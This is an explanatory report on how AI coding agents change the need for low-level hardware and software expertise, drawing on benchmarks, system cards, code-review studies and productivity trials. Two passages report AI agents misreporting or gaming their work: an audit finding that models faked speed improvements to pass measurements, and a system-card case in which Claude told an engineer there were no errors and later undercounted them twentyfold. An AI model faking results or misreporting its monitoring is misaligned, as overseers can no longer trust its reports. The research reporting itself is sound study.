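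Both studies tested GPT-5.4. It got 2% of the GPU tasks right in Jing and colleagues' test, while in Younesian and colleagues' it got every HIP improvement right and 69% of the kernels it had to write from scratch. The tasks, languages and chips differ, so the comparison is rough. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Jing and colleagues scored code that a model wrote in reply to a request, apparently without a chance to compile it, see the error and try again. Forecasts of what agents will do to GPU work should rest on tests of agents, because benchmarks of models working without those chances may badly understate what agents can do.

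Many of the kernels that agents wrote from scratch failed on input sizes the agents had never seen, even after compiling and testing. The last column of the table shows the results from Younesian and colleagues, who ran the finished kernels on eight such sizes, including awkward ones such as 37 and 4,003. For example, a kernel that handles numbers in blocks of 64 works on 128 of them, but with 100 it may skip the last 36 or read past the end. An engineer who has written such kernels would know to test for this.

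### The tests Anthropic no longer uses

Anthropic used to check whether its models could do expert engineering by giving them tasks with a known cost in human hours. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that reports how it tested the model before release, Anthropic gave these results in June 2026:

| Task | Claude Mythos 5 | What experts achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 431 times faster | 200 times in 8 hours, 300 times in 40 hours |
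| Speed up the training of a small language model | 70 times faster | 4 times in 4 to 8 hours |
| Novel Compiler (share of complex tests passed) | 85.3% | 90% in 40 hours |

The compiler task was the only one in the suite that the model had not yet passed. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reported that the company had stopped running these tests because recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them.

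The training task also exposed a human mistake. Training time depends on the processor, and Anthropic had been running the test on virtual machines that could have any of several processor types. In June 2026 it repeated the test on one fixed type. The speed-up for Claude Mythos Preview rose from 42 to 61 times, and for Opus 4.7 from 35 to 51, while the figure for Opus 4.5 hardly changed. Several published scores had been too low by about a third because of a hardware detail below the level the test was meant to measure, so judging whether the scores were reliable required knowledge of processors.

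### Where agents still fall short

Agents often stop too soon. Opus 4.5 did so on Hume's test, and Yi had to type "keep going" to GPT-5.4 repeatedly. Shetty and colleagues found that even when agents had 200 steps or more, three-quarters of the runs ended before step 100. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below its predecessor on Anthropic's training task because it usually settled for one round of further optimization, although its best attempts came close to the older model's best.

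A developer who can estimate what the hardware allows can tell whether to ask the agent for a faster program. The 10,000 by 10,000 matrix from the caching example fills 800 megabytes. If memory delivers 20 gigabytes a second, reading the whole matrix takes at least 0.04 seconds. A program that takes 0.4 seconds could therefore be much faster, while one that takes 0.05 seconds is already close to the limit. This simple estimate serves the same purpose as Hume's hint. Agents can also do this arithmetic, and may come to do it routinely.

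Agents have a second difficulty with unfamiliar machines. Opus 4.5 solved the row-and-column problem on the TPU, which was hard but well known, but failed on the puzzles, which were new. If that pattern holds, low-level expertise should stay valuable longest on new chips, before engineers have published much code for them. The evidence is thin, since only one model has a published result on the puzzles, and Younesian and colleagues tested a single AMD chip whose documentation was available to the agents.

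Agents also do worse when they have no numerical measure of their progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it especially strong where success has a clear, continuous measure and feedback is plentiful. It did much better than earlier models on a contest to train a small language model quickly, but remained below expert level on open-ended research and on judging arguments. Most of this section's benchmarks measure running time and give feedback within minutes, so they show agents at their best.

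An agent looking for security flaws often gets a clear signal too when it finds one. C and C++ programs commonly have memory-safety bugs, where the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and an input that triggers one will often crash the program. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews.

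Agents get less feedback when they diagnose a fault in a large running system. Anthropic built a test of this, CoBench, from problems its own engineers had solved. The model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at the time, and has to find the root cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores below that.

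The system card for Mythos 5 describes a case of this kind. An Anthropic employee had switched on a change to a live service and asked Claude to watch for trouble. Claude reported no sign of errors, but it had searched for only one kind, while 77,000 of another kind piled up under different names. When the failure became obvious, Claude undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. It later included in the same incident an unrelated alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before the change was switched on, and the employee asked whether that could be right.

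## Whether generated code can be trusted without knowing the layer beneath

People check code mainly by reading it, testing it, measuring how it runs, or proving mathematically that it does what it should. Some of these methods require much less low-level knowledge than others, but somebody usually has to supply that knowledge earlier, when choosing the test inputs or writing down what the program must do.

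### Reading

Reading the code takes the most knowledge, because the reader has to notice problems, such as the loop order in the matrix sum, without help.

Human reviewers also read a smaller share of the code than they used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double output within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. The company had 3.1 times as many changes to review but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and automated reviewers took on much of the extra work.

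| Share of changes | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes with no written comment from a person roughly quadrupled, but the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

The count of reversed changes is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. Developers reverse a change when it visibly breaks something, but seldom when it makes a page load a little more slowly, and the count also misses faults that nobody has found yet. The company writes mostly Ruby, TypeScript, Python and Go, so the result is weak evidence about C or GPU kernels.

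In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. About half (52%) said they carefully review most or all of the code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up, and 51% found it hard to spot faults in code that looks plausible. Of those who said they review most or all of the code carefully, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without a close look. Such actions include running privileged commands and reading files that contain passwords, and their effects may never appear in the code. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, so the true level of care may be lower.

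The amount of review on GitHub depends on which projects are counted. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated changes get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing when there is any. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes in these projects that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave weight to individual contributors.

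Reviewers are also changing what they look for. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large multinational software company. Of the 322 who answered a question about their review focus, 71% said it had shifted toward design and intent. Some interviewees said AI now clears up "lower-level" issues, by which they mostly meant small defects in the code rather than anything about hardware. A reviewer who concentrates on design may catch a bad choice of architecture but is less likely than before to come across a loop in the wrong order.

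### Testing

A tester can check a program without knowing how it works if they know what inputs to use and what outputs to expect. For GPU kernels, the expected outputs are easy to get. Yang (2026), in *PyTorch*, recommends keeping a simple, slow version of the calculation alongside the fast one and comparing their results. He expects developers to use this method on larger pieces of AI training code as agents write more of them.

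Choosing the inputs is harder. The usual test for machine-written kernels runs each one on a few random inputs of a single size and accepts it if the output is close to the slow version's. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, wrote a stricter set of twelve checks and ran most of them on 2,638 machine-written kernels that an earlier project had accepted. They found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels, and 39.5% failed in a way that no allowance for rounding could excuse. Some of the checks show what a tester has to know:

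| Check | Why a kernel might fail it |
|---|---|
| Correct on inputs of other sizes | It handles numbers in fixed blocks and skips the remainder |
| Identical output on five runs | The result depends on which thread finishes first |
| Keeps its running total in 32 bits when the inputs have 16 | A 16-bit total of ones stops growing at 2,048, because the format cannot store 2,049 |
| Passes on NaN and infinity | It replaces them with ordinary numbers |
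| Fits the chip's limits | It asks for more fast memory than the chip has |

Most of the inexcusable failures involved NaN ("not a number"), which a processor returns for calculations such as 0 ÷ 0. Ordinary arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so an engineer who finds one at the end of a calculation knows that something went wrong. In 868 of the 1,043 kernels, a NaN or infinity went in and an ordinary number came out. An easy way to make this mistake is to use the C function `fmax`, which returns the larger of two numbers, but if one of them is NaN, returns the other. A kernel that uses it to replace negative values with zero also turns every NaN into zero, and the training run continues on corrupted data.

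It is debatable whether mishandling NaN and infinity counts as a fault. Shah and Shrestha concede that a kernel's author may never have meant to handle such inputs, but they point out that each kernel was supposed to replace an existing operation exactly. Without the NaN and infinity check, the share of inexcusable failures falls from 39.5% to 8.7%. The kernels come from a dataset for training models to write kernels, so the strongest current agents may write better ones.

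Shah and Shrestha have published their checks, so even a developer who does not know what NaN is can run them and find this fault. Only the people who write such checks need this kind of knowledge, as long as the next kernel fails in ways that somebody has already thought of.

### One rounding step

A correct fast program and a correct slow one often differ in their last digits, so the tester also has to decide how much difference to accept. For sums, Shah and Shrestha use roughly

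4 × ε × √N × scale

where ε is the gap between 1 and the next number the computer can store, N is how many numbers the program adds, and the scale reflects how large they are. For the matrix with 100 million entries, this gives about 9 × 10⁻¹² times the scale with 8-byte numbers and about 0.005 times the scale with 4-byte numbers. If an agent switches to 4 bytes to make the program faster, a test with the first limit will probably reject a correct result. Somebody then has to decide whether to loosen the test by a factor of 500 million or forbid the switch.

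Differences can also come from the compiler. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which is usually faster than two separate instructions and rounds once instead of twice. The two methods give different results for a × a + c in single precision, which uses 4 bytes per number, when a = 1 + 2⁻¹² and c = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹).

The exact square of a is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴. Single-precision numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, so the square falls halfway between two of them. The processor rounds to the one whose last binary digit is zero, here 1 + 2⁻¹¹. Adding c then gives 0. The fused instruction rounds only after the addition, so it gives 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006.

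Fusing gives the exact answer in this case, but it can still break a program. Suppose a program calculates √(x × x − y × y), and x and y both equal the a above. With separate instructions, both products round the same way, so their difference and its square root are 0. If the compiler fuses the second multiplication with the subtraction, the processor subtracts the exact product from the rounded one and gets −2⁻²⁴. The square root of a negative number is NaN, so the same source code now produces NaN instead of 0.

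Triton's compiler used to fuse these operations automatically. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes a conference talk in which Neil Dhar of OpenAI explained why the company had removed this step. Automatic rewriting makes a kernel unpredictable, since a small edit can cause the compiler to treat the code differently. OpenAI used its agent Codex to make large code changes that wrote the fused instruction explicitly into its own kernels that had relied on the old behavior.

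Other companies' kernels did not get the same treatment. Barber, who works at Meta, says that people hurriedly searched their code when Dhar revealed that the change was already in the public version. An engineer who knew about fused multiply-adds could guess why an unchanged kernel gave different numbers after an update, while someone who didn't might blame the data, the kernel or the agent that wrote the kernel. An agent can make the repair once the cause is known, and may well find the cause itself if it reads the compiler's history.

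### Measuring

Anyone can time a program, but an agent can improve the measured time without making the program better. Shetty and Jain (2025), two of the researchers behind the GSO benchmark, audited the attempts of then-recent models. On average, 30% of a model's attempts faked the improvement, and 18% both faked it and passed the correctness tests. The second figure reached 30% for the worst models, such as OpenAI's o3. An AI model made the final judgments, after Shetty and Jain had checked hundreds of its verdicts by hand. Many of the fakes did not count as successes because they failed to reach the speed that GSO requires. The audited models are now more than a year old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

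Knowing the hardware's limits helps expose the most obvious false performance claims. If an agent reports that its new version sums an 800-megabyte matrix in 0.001 seconds, but memory needs about 0.04 seconds to deliver the data, the program is probably not reading all of it. A false claim of a 20% speedup is harder to detect this way because a speedup of that size is physically possible.

Measurements can mislead even when no one has manipulated them. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reran the human experts' fixes from three benchmarks three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine.

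| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert's fix was faster in every run | Fix met the benchmark's own rule in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

The last column makes GSO look worse than it is. Its rule generally requires a fix to run at least 1.2 times as fast on every test, so a fix that runs 1.25 times as fast on an Intel processor and 1.15 times as fast on an AMD processor fails, though it is a real improvement on both. SWE-Perf has a more basic problem. The typical expert fix changed the running time by only 0.03%, while repeated runs of the same task varied by about 1.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues think the change is so small because SWE-Perf reuses the projects' ordinary tests, which may barely run the code that the expert sped up.

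The agents' scores on GSO therefore depend partly on the machine that ran the test. A team that wants to know whether its own program is faster needs to measure it repeatedly on the type of processor its customers use, with enough data to exercise the changed code. It also has to decide what to measure. *SWE-Opt* (2026) criticizes benchmarks of this kind for recording running time but not memory use. A program can pass all of them by running twice as fast while using ten times as much memory, which is a poor trade-off on a phone.

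### Proof and the specification

Machine-checked proof offers the best chance of trusting code without understanding it. Such a proof is an argument that a program meets its specification, written in steps small enough for another, simple program to check. If the checker accepts every step, it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable agent wrote them. Users then have to trust only the specification and the checker, which many other people also rely on.

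Agents have greatly reduced the work such proofs take. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, describes ten agents that built a small programming language with 52 proved theorems in a weekend, without him writing a line. Lean (2026) describes a larger project, in which Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to help verify a safety component of Move, a language for digital contracts. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and still needed human ideas where the proof called for a new strategy. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, a developer describes approving new proofs from a phone, because a change that passes the automatic checks is usually correct.

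Code that has been proven to meet its specification can still be wrong if the specification is incomplete. Suppose a developer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an agent could prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, think developers will spend much of their effort on gaps like this one. They report on two meetings of researchers and industry engineers, in Singapore and New York, with 30 to 40 people at each. Participants saw developers accepting AI-written code with little scrutiny and considered manual reading an unreliable safeguard. They expected machine-checkable specifications to become the main basis for trust, with agents drafting many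 of them and developers judging whether they capture what people actually want. Roychoudhury and colleagues say future engineers need a deep understanding of such specifications but need not become experts in formal proof. They also want engineers to know a field such as finance or healthcare, and do not mention hardware. This is informed opinion from people who mostly work on the subject, and no one has tested whether engineers with these skills do better.

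### What a specification leaves out

Anyone who thinks about sorting for a minute can find the gap in the sorting example, but other gaps are invisible from the application layer. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret 16-byte key one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. An agent can prove that the program accepts only the right key. But the comparison takes slightly longer for each correct byte at the start of the guess, so an attacker who can measure those differences can find the key one byte at a time. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while trying every possible key would take up to 256¹⁶.

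The proof is still valid, because the specification did not cover time. Similarly, a proof that a database query returns the right rows does not rule out Akita's example, in which the query fetches a million rows and runs out of memory. Most proofs about software also assume that the hardware works perfectly. Memory chips occasionally change a stored bit, and on some chips a program can cause this by repeatedly reading a neighboring row of memory. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, projects such as CompCert, a verified compiler, and seL4, a verified operating-system core, have produced "islands of trust" that do not yet connect with one another or with the hardware.

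As with Ng's tradeoffs, somebody has to think of timing, memory or a faulty chip to ask about it, because the checker accepts the proof even if a requirement is missing. The knowledge can come from a specialist, a published list of common omissions, or a model that the developer asks for such a list.

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, show how far the last two can go. They studied a woman without formal software training who had agents build and review the software for a healthcare practice. She tried out the pages and workflows, and when something broke, she had the agents add a check for it. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her checks with 84 items from four outside sets of security requirements that nobody had consulted during the work. The checks covered 69 (82%). The agents may have learned those lists in training, but that doesn't disadvantage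 a user who has never read them.

The serious failures came in parts of the system that she could not see. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and reported nothing. Another monitor wrongly classified a long job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service. She learned to distrust passing tests and had specific faults recreated to confirm that the tests caught them. This is one operator and one system, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the software was secure. But as in the sorting and key examples, a person without low-level knowledge can judge what appears on the screen and depends on other programs for the rest.

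### Compilers as checkers

Compilers went through a similar change. Ferris and Bonilla recall that once FORTRAN had made it impractical to inspect every machine instruction, researchers looked for other reasons to trust compilers. In 1967 they published a proof that a simple compiler was correct, and in 1973 standard test programs for FORTRAN. A proof for a realistic compiler followed in 2009, and by 2011 researchers were testing compilers by compiling random programs and comparing the results.

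Some compiler developers now want their tools to do the same for agents. The open-source project Apache TVM has released TIRx, a language for writing GPU kernels in which the programmer or agent controls the hardware directly but declares where each block of data is stored. The compiler can then check that these declarations are consistent across the kernel, and warn early about missing coordination between threads or a race condition. Without such a check, a kernel that reads data in the wrong arrangement may run normally but produce wrong numbers. Barber quotes a later TVM post which says that in the future "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything", because agents will write the low-level code, but that developers will still need the compiler's machinery to understand and verify programs. TVM's developers have also written a formal definition of their intermediate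 representation, the form in which a compiler holds a program between source code and machine instructions, so that Lean can check statements about it.

Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, agrees that agent-written kernels make compiler infrastructure more important. Klaiber and the TVM developers work on compilers, so they have an interest in this conclusion. A group at the company Together reached a more mixed conclusion. According to Barber, its agents produced faster kernels when they could edit the source code freely, because the intermediate representation could not express some of the best changes. Limiting agents to changes the compiler can check may therefore produce slower kernels, and somebody has to decide whether the extra speed is worth the risk of unchecked changes.

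If checkers of this kind work well, most people who use kernels will need less low-level knowledge, and the few who write the checkers will need a great deal.

### Agents that review agents

Another way to manage without that knowledge is to have one agent check another. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that requiring people to review code written by agents is pointless. He says reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, while the queue grows as agents get faster. He would let independent agents approve routine changes and keep people for risky changes, new designs, and code for which a named person is legally accountable. He presents no new experiment, but other work supports part of his case. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit (2026)* describes a 2024 experiment in which models trained to criticize code caught more bugs than people working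 alone. The models also reported bugs that did not exist, though less often when paired with a person.

OpenAI already works partly in this way. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) says that a model reviews every change developers submit inside the company and that more than 80% of their reactions to its comments are positive. These reactions show the comments are useful, but developers cannot react to faults the model missed. Trębacz also lists over-reliance on the reviewer as a risk. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes.

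A second agent can also make the code worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had two models write programs and then tested how review changed the results:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

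Opus 4.7 was the better writer on these tasks, and review by the weaker model did more harm than good. A team therefore has to know which of its models is stronger on the kind of code it writes. When the model that wrote the code and the model that reviewed it disagree about a race condition, someone has to decide which is right, and a developer who does not understand threads can only ask a third model.

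Monperrus accepts that models from the same family may share blind spots when one writes code and another reviews it, and suggests using several different models that must all agree. This helps only if they make different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help? (2026)* cites an analysis of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options and equally tempting wrong answers, unrelated mistakes would match a third of the time. The most accurate models made the most similar errors.

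Suppose two models review a kernel and each misses 20% of its faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of the faults get past both, but if the second model misses 60% of the faults the first one misses, 12% do. Shared mistakes are probably most common on new hardware, where all the models have learned from the same few examples.

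## Whether expert knowledge improves what agents produce

In November 2026 Together AI, which runs open AI models for customers, reported that its agents did worse when engineers gave them more expert knowledge. This is the best evidence so far that low-level computing knowledge does not help people get better results from agents. Other experiments that autumn found large gains from a different kind of expert help.

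### Together AI's experiments

A language model produces text one piece at a time. Each piece takes a forward pass, a single run of the model from input to output, which launches many GPU kernels. Together AI's announcement, *Together Compiler*, describes a system in which agents speed up this process and keep adjusting it as customers' traffic changes. The company says the system can optimize an open model in under 24 hours and raise its throughput, the amount of work it finishes per second, by up to 3.7 times.

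The company's engineers also tried several ways of helping the agents. According to Barber, a library of expert knowledge lowered the speed-up by 25 to 31% for the same optimization time, so a 3x speed-up would fall to between 2.1x and 2.25x. Agents that started with expert-written strategies also did worse than agents given only the prompt "make this forward pass as fast as possible". Engineers' tools for research and logging slowed the work too, because agents spent up to 43% of their tool calls on understanding the system.

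The fixed time limit probably explains part of this. Reading about optimizations leaves an agent less time to test them, and a test gives a definite answer rather than the likely one found in a library. Barber also notes that the failed aids resembled the standard advice on helping agents from about six months earlier. That advice may only distract models stronger than the ones it helped.

These results test a library, a set of strategies and some tools, and a badly organized library would produce the same drop as a useless one. They also don't measure the effect of the expert knowledge that every run relied on. Together AI's engineers built a measuring system that tests kernels at several levels, evens out the variation between forward passes, and lets an agent swap in a new kernel quickly. Without it, an agent might keep a change that only looked faster by chance.

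They also wrote a cost model, which predicts how fast a design will run before anyone builds it. A large model can be spread over several GPUs in many ways, and each way needs different kernels. If there are 40 ways and an agent needs six hours to optimize the kernels for each, trying them all would take 240 hours. The cost model estimates how fast each way will run from the speed of the chips, their memory and the links between them. If the agent works on only the three it predicts will be fastest, the work takes 18 hours.

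Writing a cost model requires knowing what limits the hardware. Barber reports no run without the cost model or the measuring system, so it is unknown how much of the 3.7-fold gain came from them. But the experts went from telling the agent what to write to deciding what it should measure and which options it could ignore.

### Notes written for one task

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-Bench*, gave agents expert notes and got the opposite result. Five models wrote GPU kernels for 26 tasks, such as attention, the operation in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. Each model did each task twice with the same tools, hardware and limit of 350 turns, once with notes on how an expert had designed a kernel for that task and once without. The notes covered the algorithm, the movement of data, and low-level techniques such as moving data while the chip is still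 calculating, but did not include the expert's code or exact settings.

The notes cut the number of incorrect results from 9 to 2 out of 130. The three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, got every task right with or without the notes, but their average speed-up rose from 1.69 to 2.49 times, so their kernels ran about 47% faster with the notes.

One task comes from Muon, a method for training neural networks. The task starts with a matrix X of 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns and updates it in five steps. In each step, a straightforward program multiplies X by its transpose (X with rows and columns swapped) to get a smaller square matrix R, calculates another square matrix P from R, and multiplies X by P. This takes two large multiplications per step, or ten in all.

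The expert's notes point out that every step only multiplies X by a square matrix, so the program can combine the square matrices first:

X₅ = (P₄P₃P₂P₁P₀) × X₀

It can also calculate each new R from the old one, as PRPᵀ, without going back to X. Rounding errors build up, so the notes tell the agent to update X after two steps and start again from there. The program then needs four large multiplications instead of ten. It does more small ones, but each takes only about 37% as much arithmetic.

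A mathematician who had never programmed a GPU could have found this shortcut. The low-level notes for the same task cover techniques such as calculating only half of a symmetric matrix and writing each result to two places. The 47% figure is for all the notes together, so it does not show how much the hardware knowledge alone contributed. The notes also came from finished expert kernels, so they described a design already known to work, which a developer with good general knowledge would have to invent first.

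Still, the contrast with Together AI's library suggests that expert knowledge helps an agent when somebody has already picked out the part that applies. *KLineage* (2026), which extracts optimization skills from expert code, supports this explanation. It argues that agents often cannot tell when an optimization is safe, because expert code does not state the conditions it depends on. The method simplifies an expert kernel one step at a time, checks that it still works, and records the reverse of each step as a technique, along with the conditions for using it. On five workloads, agents with these records wrote faster kernels than agents using other recent methods that store lessons from earlier attempts.

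Agents may also need written knowledge more for newer hardware. *KernelShift* (2026) tested whether documentation from the chip designer Arm helped an agent write fast code for Arm processors. The documentation made no difference for SVE, a set of instructions that work on many numbers at once, but it helped with SME2, a newer set for matrices. Only 20 kernels used SME2, and the comparison covered only one agent.

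### Questions instead of answers

In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) built two agents to write attention kernels for an Nvidia GPU. The target was FlashAttention-3, a kernel written by human experts.

The first agent had a lot of expert help. At each step, a program chose one of sixteen optimizations that people had described in advance and prompted the model to apply it. The prompt included a diagnosis from the profiler, extracts from the documentation and hints from expert libraries. More than a third of a typical prompt was reference material. After 133 steps, which took about 62 hours and cost $660, the agent's best kernel was half as fast as FlashAttention-3.

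The second agent, KernelSeek, was an ordinary coding agent with ordinary tools. A checking program would not let it stop until its kernel was correct and fast enough, and a person occasionally asked it a question. In the same week, on the same machine and 26 test configurations, its kernel ran at 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. Later versions reached 1.16 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 and, on a newer chip, 1.46 times the speed of FlashAttention-4.

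Over the whole project, the agent made about 71 tool calls for every message from a person. Oliaro and colleagues read the 162 messages and found that every large gain followed a question rather than a message that supplied information. These questions either sent the agent to a different layer of the system or challenged a limit it had claimed.

One of their examples is "Is the baseline winning on kernel cycles or only on wallclock?" Suppose the agent's kernel takes 50 microseconds in total and FlashAttention-3 takes 40. If both spend 35 of those on the GPU, the agent's extra 10 microseconds are spent while the main processor launches the kernel, and rewriting the kernel will not help. A person can ask this question without being able to write kernels, but they have to know that a launch takes time and that the total doesn't show that time separately, which is low-level knowledge of the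 diagnostic kind.

Oliaro and colleagues say that the person contributed doubt but no knowledge of CUDA that the agent lacked. That fits Hume's experience with Opus 4.5, which found a faster program once it was told that one existed. But in Oliaro and colleagues' comparison, a person supervised KernelSeek while the other agent worked alone, so the result may reflect the value of any attentive supervisor. A better comparison would change only the human input. They cite a contest of that kind in which, on every kernel, agents with directions from experts beat the same agents working alone.

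It is less clear how much the supervisor needs to know. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) found that agents keep making small adjustments after progress has stopped, miss useful outside examples, and abandon good changes when an unrelated bug appears at the same time. It concludes that a person with limited knowledge of the field can often correct these mistakes, and that deep expertise in CUDA is not always necessary. Suspecting that a crash has nothing to do with the latest change probably takes more experience than noticing that progress has stopped.

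Expert questions can also be written down for an agent to ask itself. Oliaro and colleagues compiled 101 general questions, 29 from their project's own records and 72 only from public accounts of other engineers' work. Nobody has tested those 72 yet. If the questions work on other kernels, a team could get much of the benefit of an expert's questioning without an expert.

### Programming the hardware directly again

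Experts who use agents are also dropping some of the tools they built to make hardware easier to program. *Retire the Abstractions*, an August 2026 Stanford post by Sul and Ré, describes this in their work on megakernels, which are very large GPU programs that each do the work of many separate kernels. In 2025 they found megakernels too complicated to keep in their heads, so they relied on a layer of abstraction, and they still spent a couple of months fixing race conditions and deadlocks (threads waiting for each other forever). In 2026 they used agents to build a megakernel for a more complex kind of model, without the abstraction.

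Sul and Ré say that agents can now write some single kernels, such as a fast matrix multiplication, almost automatically. The user still has to specify in the prompt which instructions to use from PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, and how to divide the work among groups of threads. Agents cannot yet produce a megakernel from one request. Sul and Ré write that the ideas behind their own megakernel "still mattered just as much", but were much easier to express to an agent than in code.

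They expect special languages for writing GPU kernels to be the next tools to disappear, probably in 2027, including their own ThunderKittens, which they still maintain. An agent can now handle the details that such a language hides from its user. An expert could then work directly with the hardware again, as programmers did before FORTRAN, but would describe the instructions instead of typing them.

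If Sul and Ré are right, knowing how a GPU moves data and schedules threads would become more useful, because an expert could apply it to every kernel without fitting it into a language someone else designed. Knowing the details of a particular GPU language, which people often learn at the same time, would become less useful. Apache TVM (2026) made a similar bet with its kernel language, TIRx.

This may not help people who are still learning. Sul and Ré note that abstractions also pass knowledge on to people who don't have it, and admit that they may have "just described a comfortable position for people who are already trained". They knew their field deeply, and they kept the reference programs and error limits they used to detect when an agent's kernel was wrong. They also warn that ten teams with ten custom megakernels would have ten separate sets of faults, whereas teams that share a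 library test the same code.

Whether tuning a kernel is "nearly automated" also depends on how much work experts have already put into it. *KernelShift* compared agents with existing expert code on 79 kernels for SVE, and the agents did best against the weakest expert code. In one case, the expert version was only 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and a typical agent's version was 6 times as fast as the expert's. Where experts had made the code 25 to 29 times as fast as the plain version, the agents reached only 57 to 69% of the experts' speed. Agents can therefore replace much ordinary tuning, but the best engineers stay ahead on the kernels that matter most.

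### Years of experience are a different thing

The evidence so far concerns a small group of specialists. Among developers in general, researchers have mostly measured how long people have used AI or how long they have worked, and neither is a good measure of low-level knowledge.

Anthropic (2026) studied a million conversations from one week in February for its *Anthropic Economic Index report*. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, with Claude judging which conversations had succeeded. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kinds of task, and 4 when it also took account of country, model and type of use. Anthropic suggests that people learn to use the model better with practice, but notes that early users may have been more skilled from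 the start and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

This report measures experience as time since signing up, so its data do not support Bhati's use of it as a sign that experienced engineers gain more and more from agents while newcomers fall behind. An engineer with twenty years in operating systems who joined in January counts as less experienced than a student who joined the previous summer. Most of the conversations were also not about programming.

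Field experiments come closer to testing the effect of expertise, since they separate junior developers from senior ones. The largest included 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and gave some of them access to an AI assistant. On average, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) puts the gains at 21 to 40% for juniors and 7 to 16% for seniors. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes the same research as showing little or no gain for senior developers who knew their code.

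These experiments tested an early autocomplete tool. Such a tool only saves typing for a developer who already knows what to write, but it also gives a beginner ideas. Agents can shift the advantage to the expert, as the worked example of writing and checking showed. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest gains from AI and the most trouble reviewing its code.

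The best-known evidence about experts is a trial by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

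The models in that trial, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, and METR's own later results differ. It repeated the experiment from August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Range of likely values |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
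| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

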